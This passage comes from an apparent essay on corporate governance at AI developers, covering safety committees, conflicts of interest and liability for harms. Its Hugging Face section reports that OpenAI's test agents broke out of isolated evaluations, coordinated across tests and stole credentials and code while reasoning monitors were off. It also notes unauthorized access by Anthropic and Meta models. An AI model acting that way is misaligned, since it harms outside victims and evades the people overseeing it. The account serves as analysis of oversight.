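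Anthropic's defenders have relied on the differences between its structure and OpenAI's. In November 2023, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether OpenAI's crisis could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer is plausible because the trustees of Anthropic's trust have to act through directors, and other people can overrule them. But those limits could also give someone mainly concerned with safety a reason to doubt that the trust would stop a profitable release.

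### Guardians without leverage or expertise

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that guardians can do much. He proposes two tests for structures like these. They must change what companies decide about safety or ethics, and they must not destroy the value they are supposed to protect, for example by driving away investors and staff. He thinks OpenAI's earlier structure and Anthropic's trust both have difficulty passing.

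Weiss argues that formal powers, such as board seats and vetoes, are only part of the control over a startup. Someone who supplies its money, computing power or technical knowledge can influence the board without having a vote. Guardians who care only about the public might still give in if they believed that the company would otherwise fail and leave the public worse off.

Anthropic's finances show how such pressure could arise. Its November filing disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The company would owe the money even if its trustees persuaded the board to stop releasing models. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which sell chips or cloud computing, were among the partners due to invest $26 billion alongside the public offering.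 Strategic partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has no general votes, but a supplier could still threaten to withhold chips.

A three-month delay would be much easier to afford. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, enough to pay all of that year's commitments. The problem of leverage therefore seems most serious for guardians who want a long pause or want to abandon a line of research.

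Guardians may also know too little. Weiss distinguishes managers who ignore a danger because of a conflict of interest from managers who honestly fail to notice or understand it. Guardians can help with conflicts, but they may be worse than the founders at recognizing technical dangers. An outside trustee who reads that the hospital model's safeguards fail one time in twenty may not know whether the test was realistic or what else the safety function should have tested, and she depends on people who work for the founders to explain.

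OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General partly answers this objection. The SSC's chair can attend the company's board meetings and must receive any additional safety information that the company's board gets. The company must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff, models and research without charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. If the SSC suspected that a test was poor, it could ask the company's researchers to explain it, although they would still be the company's employees.

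Anthropic has a weaker answer. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The founders have the technical knowledge that the trustees lack, and the power they get from the Class F share could compensate for that gap. But each founder also owns about $20 billion of stock, so relying on their expertise brings back the conflict of interest that the trust was supposed to remove. According to The Straits Times, the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the conflict but would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

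Weiss is equally doubtful about capping investors' profits, which OpenAI did until 2025. A cap has little effect on a technology company that invests mainly to learn about new models or find customers for its cloud services. Other investors can make money from the startup through separate commercial deals. Weiss also expects capped investors to avoid financial risk. An investor whose stake has reached a $1 billion cap, for example, gains nothing if the company becomes more valuable but loses if its value falls far enough. She may therefore oppose spending money now on safety work that would pay off in ten years, but she also has little reason to support a reckless launch that could ruin the company.

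He thinks companies need special legal forms less than their founders believe, partly because the business judgment rule and promises not to sue can already protect directors who spend money on safety. People in Silicon Valley also avoid suing startups because it would damage their own reputations.

This is a good argument about what directors may do, but OpenAI's rule also requires them to ignore certain considerations. A director of an ordinary corporation who wants to launch the hospital model can say that stockholders need the revenue, but an OpenAI director cannot give that reason. Even if no court ever heard the case, other directors, the SSC and the safety staff could object when someone gave that reason in a meeting.

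Weiss also worries that unusual structures will deter the investors and employees that responsible developers need. But Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz, and its offering then set a record. Weiss seems to have overestimated this risk, at least for a leading developer, though a smaller company might find investors harder to persuade. Anthropic's investors may have bought the stock because they expect the trust never to cost them much, so the company's success doesn't show that they have accepted strong guardians.

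## How commercial leadership and safety functions come into conflict

When an AI developer's safety staff and commercial leaders disagree, usually nobody has broken a fiduciary duty. The head of safety and the chief executive both owe loyalty to the company. If the head of safety wants to delay a model intended for hospitals and the chief executive wants to launch it, both may honestly be trying to serve the company, but the chief executive can dismiss her. She owes the hospitals no fiduciary duty, and warning them herself could breach her duty to the company.

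Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, lost a disagreement of this kind. His team worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, but when Leike resigned in May 2024 he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company had to keep improving its safety work and that it was fine if this delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI closed the team and spread its work across the company. Leike probably had no legal claim to the computing power, because dividing it among teams is a business decision for management.

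Six features of AI developers can favor the commercial side in such disagreements. They pay staff in equity, and they take money on terms that depend on growth or restructuring. Their executives have investments elsewhere, and some of their directors run companies that buy their products. The same people may sit on both the board that runs the business and the board that oversees it. Safety committees may depend on management for information and staff.

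### Pay in equity and amoral drift

If delaying the hospital model lowered the company's value by $2 billion, an engineer who owned 0.01% of the stock would lose $200,000. If employees together owned a fifth of the company, they would lose $400 million. A safety researcher who recommended the delay would know that it would cost her and her colleagues money.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* includes this kind of pay in a larger argument about why companies abandon their social aims. Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" with listed companies in mind. Suppose a bidder wants to buy an AI developer and release its models without waiting for safety fixes, and offers $10 a share more than the market price. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000. She would give up $5,000 to protect the hospitals if the decision were hers alone, but there is only a one in 10,000 chance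 that her shares will decide the outcome. She feels responsible for only 50 cents' worth of harm, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins even though most of them would have preferred the safer company. A board that wants to keep its job can prevent the bid by releasing models early itself, which leaves the bidder with no extra profit to offer.

Hart and Zingales suggest several defenses that take power away from ordinary shareholders, including charter provisions, founders' shares with extra votes, and a board like that of a charitable foundation. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from shareholders but remained exposed to pressure for profit, because they had given a share of future profits to "superstakeholders" they could not replace. These include AI researchers, who are scarce, and the large technology companies that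 supply computing power. Reformers usually think a board should protect employees and suppliers from shareholders' demands for profit. Once employees and suppliers own part of the profits, they want much the same thing as shareholders, and they can also leave or withhold chips. The chapter therefore predicted that both companies would keep drifting toward maximizing profit.

This prediction is hard to test. A developer that wants to do safety research also needs revenue, so one person may see a product launch as drift from the mission and another as a way to fund it. Equity also gives employees some reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company. Anthropic has since blocked the takeover route by giving its founders a voting majority, but the founders and many employees still own stock.

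### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best evidence for the superstakeholder argument is what happened after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board had full legal power to dismiss him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Transformer puts the share who signed at 95%, which would be about 730 people. They demanded that the board resign and reinstate Altman. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

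Employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their equity at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and The Information reported that the dismissal had jeopardized the sale. But they probably had other motives too. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them only a vague explanation. Several employees known for their concern about safety did not sign the letter, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Leike, although Leike also called on the board to resign.

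It is less clear that the board was acting on a safety concern. According to Transformer's account of the reporting, the directors believed that Altman had misled them. He allegedly led one director to believe that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted a third, Helen Toner, removed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. The public record doesn't show that the directors and Altman were fighting over a particular model. One former director later said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Concerns about honesty and safety overlap, though, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it.

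An investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino. Their testimony supports their original explanation, but they were defending a decision that had led to most of them losing their seats.

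Jesse Fried, the Harvard scholar who studied Ben & Jerry's, told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they intended. Altman stayed, while several leading researchers and the directors who had worried about safety left. By May 2024, Transformer had counted eight recent departures of people known for their safety concerns. Altman's dismissal can't explain all of them, since OpenAI reportedly fired two of the eight for allegedly leaking information. Still, the episode is strong evidence that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff won't work for anyone else.

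### Money with conditions

Investors without a vote can still influence a developer through the terms of their funding. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more traditional for-profit business. The nonprofit's directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose, but when deciding how much control to give up, they also had to consider that refusing might leave the company owing billions of dollars.

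These terms gave investors less than they might have wanted. OpenAI first proposed making the nonprofit a minority shareholder with no control over the business, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the nonprofit keep control over safety. Investors accepted the compromise, and SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring. The pressure could return. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

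*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the exhibits it published with its registration statement, so stockholders can't tell how close the company is to missing one.

Suppose the developer of the hospital model must earn $20 billion in a quarter to receive its next $10 billion of funding. It expects to earn $21 billion, including $2 billion from the new model. Delaying the model would reduce its revenue to $19 billion, so it would miss the target and perhaps lose the $10 billion in funding as well. Even directors with no personal stake in the company would feel this pressure, since they'd have to find the money elsewhere.

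Amazon's terms put less direct pressure on Anthropic to release models. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in installments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Holding back a finished model wouldn't necessarily affect those milestones. Amazon has no votes, board seat or observer at Anthropic, and its stake cannot exceed 12%.

Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's suppliers, resellers and competitors. Customers who bought through their cloud platforms accounted for 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Either company could make a long delay expensive for Anthropic without having a seat on its board. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that relying on so few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise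 to conflicts of interest".

### Outside investments and customers on the board

Executives can also own stakes in companies that do business with the developer. In June 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was discussing buying large amounts of electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Altman, who chaired Helion's board and had invested $375 million in it in 2021, recused himself from the talks. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said that Altman had been open about his investments and had followed the company's conflict-of-interest policies. In March 2026, Altman left Helion's board while the two companies explored working together on a larger scale.

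Recusal deals with the danger that Altman would get OpenAI to pay Helion too much, but it is less effective against his influence on how much electricity OpenAI needs. A chief executive who owns part of a power company gains from a plan to build data centers quickly, whoever negotiates the contract, and may lose if his AI company pauses training for safety reasons. The people negotiating on OpenAI's behalf also report to him, directly or indirectly. This doesn't show that his investment changed any decision about safety, and OpenAI would need enormous amounts of electricity even if he had no stake in Helion.

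A director whose company is a customer has a more ambiguous conflict. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the two bankers who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. A bank that has built its customer service on OpenAI's models might want the next model soon and at a low price, so its chief executive might be impatient with a three-month delay. But hackers often target banks, so the same director might want OpenAI to hold back a model that helps people break into networks. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say which directors it considers independent and by what standard.

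### The same people on both boards

The overlap between OpenAI's two boards extends to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In November 2025, the SSC consisted of its chair, Zico Kolter, and three members of the company's board: Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If the company's directors approved the hospital model and the SSC then reviewed it, three of the committee's four members would be reviewing their own board's decision. Ebrahim finds it hard to see how the directors can oversee themselves.

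Under Delaware law, a director who sits on two companies' boards owes her full duties to each. In Weinberger v. UOP (1983), Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, was buying the rest for $21 a share. Two directors who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, which found that any price up to $24 would be a good investment. They did not show it to UOP's other directors. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the two directors owed UOP undiluted loyalty and should have either shared the study or stayed out of the deal.

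UOP at least had other directors who could have used the study to ask for more money. When two boards are almost identical, there may be no other directors who could be told and could object. The one advantage of the overlap is that the nonprofit's directors already know what the company's directors know. They don't have to rely on the company to pass on the results of a failed safety test, provided that management gave those results to the company's board.

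### A safety committee that depends on management

The SSC can halt a release, but it must first learn that something is wrong. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded shortly after the restructuring, describes the committee as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, thought relying on four volunteers alone would be a serious failure. He also wondered whether they would have the nerve to block a product worth billions of dollars.

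Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Whitmer belongs to that campaign, so the two assessments are not independent. OpenAI may also have given the committee help that it hasn't disclosed.

Kolter gave the most encouraging evidence about the SSC when he testified at the Musk trial in 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He also said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

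This shows that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. But nobody has said publicly which models it delayed, for how long, or whether this happened before or after the October 2025 restructuring. The lack of resistance would show that OpenAI takes safety very seriously if the delay cost it $2 billion in revenue, but would mean much less if the delay lasted three days while staff finished a report. Kolter was also testifying in a case where OpenAI benefited from showing that its nonprofit still had real control, though he was under oath.

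### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in what were supposed to be isolated environments. About 1,200 agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. They took internal credentials and copied private code. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, describes the main decisions:

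- In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages. It did not understand the significance.
- On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cyber evaluations on July 7.
- The attack took place over the following weekend. OpenAI realized about a week later that its models were responsible, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.
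- On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.
- On August 18, it announced new safeguards and steps to slow down training. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

OpenAI has monitors that check a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior, but the company acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

*Not For Private Gain* considers the attack foreseeable and avoidable. That judgment is easier to make now than it was on June 27, when staff may have seen only some odd network traffic. The published facts are equally consistent with people trying to keep to a schedule and with a misunderstanding. Nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI recognized the danger and chose revenue over safety.

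The incident is stronger evidence about how information reaches the SSC. The committee's powers cover all safety decisions, but it can't use them on events that nobody reports to it. Someone at OpenAI knew about the agents' messages for weeks. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about them or about earlier failures to contain the models, or whether the committee knew on July 7 that the evaluations were resuming. OpenAI has said only that the SSC would oversee the investigation afterwards. The models were still in internal testing, so a committee that waited for management to propose a release would have had no occasion to intervene.

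OpenAI's nonprofit strengthened the SSC in September, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, joined the committee and the nonprofit's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that loss of control over AI could come very soon and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His expertise can help the committee question what management tells it. If he stays off the company's board, he also reduces the overlap between the two boards. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

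### Three dismissals

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. The only reason he received, which nobody put in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

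The three researchers wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. They worried that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. In a note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

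Outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies have good reasons to protect confidential information, and an employee who mishandles it may also have sincere worries about safety. But management investigated and dismissed someone who had been helping an outside body examine management's own failures. The SSC was overseeing the same examination, and it is not public whether the committee heard about the dismissals beforehand.

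One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR, has not come true so far. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organizations whose staff will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They will work under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. The assessments would reduce the SSC's dependence on management if the assessors can take their findings straight to the committee.

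### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Less is public about such conflicts at other developers. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, after staff accidentally left them in environments that weren't isolated, but it judges OpenAI's incident the most serious. There seems to be no public record of what Anthropic told the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust about its incident, or of the trustees ever delaying a model.

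Anthropic has told investors about a conflict between caution and competition. Mowshowitz concludes from its registration statement that the company will bring in outside evaluators but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and it claims that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Christiano fears that this process could lead to a sudden, irreversible loss of control. OpenAI is also trying to automate AI development this way, so its Safety and Security Committee may have to decide whether to slow down work that both companies consider essential to their business.

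The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had spent years seeking a legal structure that would give it more independence from Google, and that Google had ended the talks. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. A reorganization like this might spread safety knowledge among the people who build products, which is how OpenAI described the end of its Superalignment team, but it also leaves fewer people whose main job is to raise objections.

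Both examples are old and are weak evidence of how Google and Meta decide on releases now. Neither company has a body like OpenAI's nonprofit that can override investors, so management can settle a disagreement with its safety staff without creating a public dispute. The shortage of evidence is therefore a poor reason to think Google and Meta have fewer conflicts than OpenAI.

### Which remedies would help

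Critics of OpenAI's structure most often ask for disclosure, recusal, separate boards, or independent staff and lawyers for the people overseeing safety. Each of these measures addresses only some of the conflicts.

| Source of conflict | Disclosure | Recusal | Separate boards | Own staff and counsel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay in equity | Shows who has how much at stake | Impractical if most decision-makers own stock | Helps if the overseers own no stock | Helps if the staff own no stock |
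| Finance with conditions | Shows what a delay would cost | No effect | Little effect | Lawyers could negotiate exceptions for safety |
| Executives' outside holdings | Lets others spot the conflict | Closes it for a particular deal, but not for general strategy | Little effect | Gives the board advice from people who don't report to the executive |
| Directors' companies as customers | Lets others spot the conflict | Closes it for a particular contract, but not for releases | Helps if the overseers have no such ties | Little effect |
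| Same people on both boards | No effect | Helps with a particular vote | Closes it | Gives directors separate advice for each role |
| Dependence on management | Helps if management must report incidents | No effect | Can make it worse | Closes most of it |

The other remedies often depend on disclosure, although disclosure alone does not settle any of the conflicts. A director can't be asked to step aside over an investment the other directors don't know about. Once an interest is disclosed, recusal works well for a single contract, such as one for Helion's electricity, because disinterested people can take over. It is less suited to the decision about the hospital model, because if every director who owned stock or ran a customer's business stayed out, there might be nobody left to decide.

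Separate boards would stop directors from reviewing their own decisions, but the nonprofit's directors would then know less about the company. They would need staff who could read test results, talk to researchers in confidence and notice when a report was missing. They would also need a lawyer whose only client was the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the nonprofit has such a lawyer. A nonprofit with a stake worth well over $100 billion could easily afford the staff and the lawyer. Management would still control access to the models and the computers, so the staff would need a right to inspect them directly.

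The SSC could also ask for a say in the dismissal of anyone who briefs it or works with outside investigators. If it had reviewed the evidence against Korbak, Wang and Balesni, it could have confirmed any breach of confidence without publishing the details, or stopped the dismissals if it found retaliation.

These measures do little about equity or conditional funding. A company could pay its head of safety and her staff in cash instead of stock, but they would earn less than colleagues whose stock rose, and some would leave for better offers. Funding agreements are easier to change. If an investor agreed to extend its deadline whenever a safety committee ordered a delay, the developer of the hospital model could spend three months fixing it without losing the next $10 billion.

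## Where bargained duties leave the public out

A developer could adopt recusal, separate boards and better funding terms and still release a model that does more harm than good. These remedies mainly protect a company from people who put their own interests first. They help much less when a release benefits the company but harms people outside it. The contractarian argument has the same limit, since it justifies a bargain only if the parties themselves bear the consequences.

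### A release that every party favors

Suppose a small AI developer can earn $50 million by releasing a model now. There is a 1% chance that criminals will use the model in an attack that costs hospitals, banks and their customers $20 billion. The developer is worth $1 billion, counting its cash, equipment and expected profits. If the attack happens and the victims win in court, they will take all of that and the company will close.

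A 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, so the company comes out $40 million ahead on average. The victims would bear the other $19 billion, which is an expected loss of $190 million.

| | Gain from the release | Expected loss | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company and its investors | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million gain |
| Everyone else | None | $190 million | $190 million loss |
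| Society as a whole | $50 million | $200 million | $150 million loss |

Everyone with a say in the decision has a reason to favor the release. An investor who owns a tenth of the company gains $4 million on average, and the chief executive and the safety researchers also gain if they own stock. Better information wouldn't change this, because the investors can know about the 1% chance and still want the money. A director with no private interest who read the safety report carefully and voted to launch would have met her duties of loyalty and care. A judge who asked what the investors and managers would have agreed to in advance would find that they wanted the release.

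The company would hold back only if it stood to lose at least $5 billion, because 1% of $5 billion is $50 million. If the victims had only an even chance of proving their case, the figure would rise to $10 billion.

The example treats the company's profit as the only benefit of the release. Customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it, and if they gained an extra $150 million, society would break even. So a company can also be too cautious from the public's point of view, because it ignores benefits it can't charge for as well as harms it won't have to pay for.

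### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The company's losses stop at $1 billion partly because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. If shareholders had to pay the victims in proportion to their stakes, the investor with a tenth of the company would face a 1% chance of losing $2 billion, or $20 million on average, in return for $5 million of the profit. She would vote against the release. Limited liability is useful, though, because few people would buy shares in a company they can't supervise if they could lose their homes over its mistakes.

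Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it can't pay in full for the harm a court holds it liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how such a party behaves. In one example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build the plant even when the risk isn't worth taking.

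Shavell's model also covers how carefully a company acts once it has decided to go ahead. The company chooses a level of care that costs *x*, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. If an accident would cause a loss of *L*, the best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A company whose assets, *y*, are smaller than *L* can't lose more than *y*. If it is indifferent to risk and liable for any harm it causes, it will minimize *x + p(x)y* instead. It will therefore take too little care, and if its assets are small enough it will take none.

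Suppose the AI developer could spend $30 million on a fix that cut the chance of the attack from 1% to 0.01%. The fix would reduce society's expected loss by $198 million and make the release worthwhile. But it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $9.9 million, so the company would release the model without it.

Shavell found that this problem is smaller when the law holds companies liable only for negligence, because a company then has a stronger reason to take proper care: doing so frees it from liability completely. That isn't enough here, since the company would still have to spend $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. A negligence rule also lets companies, including rich ones, avoid paying for accidents that happen despite proper care, so they may release too many risky models.

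Voluntary insurance is unlikely to solve the problem, because the company's investors would rather keep the money than pay for full coverage. Insuring the full $20 billion would cost at least $200 million, and $190 million of that would pay for losses the company could otherwise leave to its victims.

The largest developers could pay $20 billion, so the example as it stands doesn't describe them, but some of the harms that worry safety researchers are much larger. A company worth $1.5 trillion might have a model that would earn it $2 billion and carry a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in damage. The company's expected loss is at most $1.5 billion, so it gains at least $500 million on average by going ahead. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, five times the profit.

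### Why the public cannot buy a better deal

In the first example, outsiders stand to lose $190 million on average and the company stands to gain $40 million. If the outsiders paid the company $60 million to hold the model back, both sides would be better off. Ronald Coase, the economist behind the idea of the hypothetical bargain, showed that people would make such deals if bargaining cost nothing.

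Bargaining with the public is expensive. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over 100 million people. Each has an expected loss of $1.90 and would need to contribute 60 cents. Finding them, explaining the danger and collecting the money would probably cost more than $1.90 each. Many would also refuse to pay and hope that others would, since anyone who didn't contribute would be just as safe.

Most members of the public don't know there is anything to bargain over. The developer has the test results and good reasons to keep them private, including that publishing a weakness may help criminals. If the public paid developers to hold back dangerous models, developers would also have a reason to build more of them.

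An AI system that damaged institutions or the environment for fifty years would harm people who haven't been born yet. They can't sign a contract today, and nobody has clear authority to sign for them. Their parents may care about them, but also have their own financial needs to meet.

The example also assigns a monetary value to every harm. Courts award money when someone dies, but it goes to the family, and most people wouldn't accept any sum to be killed. In the worst case that safety researchers discuss, the loss of human control over AI, there might be no court left to hear claims and nobody left to collect. The developer's owners would suffer too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But each owner weighs only her own life and the lives of people she cares about, while the decision puts billions of others at risk.

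### A duty to shareholders' other investments

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and other directors of the company, trying to extend directors' existing duties to cover outsiders' losses. Travis Laster, the judge in the Fugue case, dismissed the lawsuit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024).

McRitchie argued that directors owe their duties to "stockholders", and that sensible stockholders spread their money across many companies, so their returns follow the whole economy. On this view, Meta's directors had to consider the damage its products did elsewhere in the economy. Institutions, which usually hold shares in many companies, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded stock. Zuckerberg had about $67.6 billion in Meta, and McRitchie claimed that this gave him a conflict of interest because he gained when Meta profited at the economy's expense.

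The argument sometimes works for the small AI developer. Suppose an investor owns 1% of the developer and 1% of every other listed company, and that $12 billion of the unpaid damage would fall on those companies. On average, releasing the model would gain her $400,000 from the developer and lose her $1.2 million on her other shares, so she wants the developer to hold it back. If only $3 billion of the damage fell on listed companies, she would lose $300,000 on those shares and favor the release. Her portfolio wouldn't reflect harm to patients, public hospitals or people who own no stock.

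Laster held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in the particular company. Delaware Supreme Court decisions assumed this, so he had no power to change it, and he also doubted that changing it would help. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that someone who owns two competing companies gains if both cut production and raise prices, while their customers lose.

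Laster took the problem of externalities seriously but thought state corporate law was "the wrong tool for the job." Delaware is a small state, and companies that disliked its rules could incorporate elsewhere. He assumed McRitchie's allegations were true and dismissed the case before trial, so the decision doesn't establish how much harm Meta caused.

The ruling leaves directors plenty of freedom to be cautious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) stresses that the business judgment rule still protects their discretion, as long as shareholders tolerate how they use it. The small developer's directors could turn down the $50 million if they honestly believed the release threatened the company's long-term value, but the law doesn't require them to do so for the public's sake.

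Founders can go further in the charter. Laster suggested a clause limiting a company to businesses that don't profit at the expense of the whole economy. A stockholder could then ask a court to cancel an action that violated the clause. But adopting it would cost the small developer's founders $40 million in expected profit, and the hospitals still couldn't enforce it.

The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025) describes a possible drawback of pointing companies toward these options. Some critics had feared that special forms such as the PBC would lead people to expect less of ordinary corporations, and the center thinks Laster's remarks support that concern. It also suggests that courts may now defer more to companies that choose a social purpose, which could protect those companies from investors who object to it.

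### Balancing without a right to sue

A PBC's directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects. But under section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, neither the public benefit in the charter nor the effects of the company's conduct gives the directors a duty to those people. The hospitals could still sue the company under ordinary accident law, but they couldn't sue its directors for getting the balance wrong.

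Stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests if they own enough shares. At a listed company worth $1.5 trillion, section 367 requires them to own $2 million in shares, about 1/750,000 of the company, which 200 people with $10,000 each could reach together. If the same company were unlisted, stockholders would need 2%, or $30 billion.

The threshold is therefore much easier to meet at a listed company such as Anthropic than at an unlisted one such as OpenAI. A hospital group could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock. But Delaware generally requires the plaintiff in a derivative suit to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision, so a hospital that bought shares after an attack would be too late. Any damages would also go to the company that had harmed the hospital.

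Stockholders who could sue have little reason to, because the release in the example makes them richer on average. The terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let certain stockholders sue the trustees, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the same problem there: stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable.

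### Reputation, liability and regulation

Contractarians can reply that companies have more to fear than lawsuits. Laster wrote that directors who let a company become a "pariah" through the harm it does won't be able to create lasting value for its stockholders. Customers can leave, and skilled employees can refuse to work there.

This is a good reply for a company with a valuable future. Suppose the small developer had $1 billion in assets but was worth $6 billion because investors expected large profits. If the attack would destroy the whole business, its expected loss would be $60 million, and it would decide against the release. But concern for reputation can't make a company account for harm beyond its own value, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Reputation also suffers only if people know who caused the harm, and OpenAI itself took about a week to realize that its models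 had attacked Hugging Face. Even when people do know, customers may stay if they like the product and somebody else was hurt.

A second reply accepts that corporate law doesn't protect outsiders and leaves their protection to liability and regulation. Delaware law supports this division of labor by forbidding directors to break the law for profit. If a legislature banned the release and set a fine of $20 million, the company would still be $20 million ahead on average by ignoring the ban and paying the fine, but its directors couldn't lawfully choose to do so. Laster quotes, and entirely rejects, Easterbrook and Fischel's 1982 argument that managers may, and should, break economic regulations when doing so is profitable.

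For harms larger than a company's assets, Shavell considers several remedies, each with a weakness:

- **Compulsory insurance.** The small developer would have to pay a premium of about $200 million, so it would cancel the release. But if insurers can't tell how careful a company is, insured companies have less reason to take care.
- **Minimum assets.** A company with at least $5 billion at risk would turn down the release. The rule would also exclude smaller companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average, though not for the worst case.
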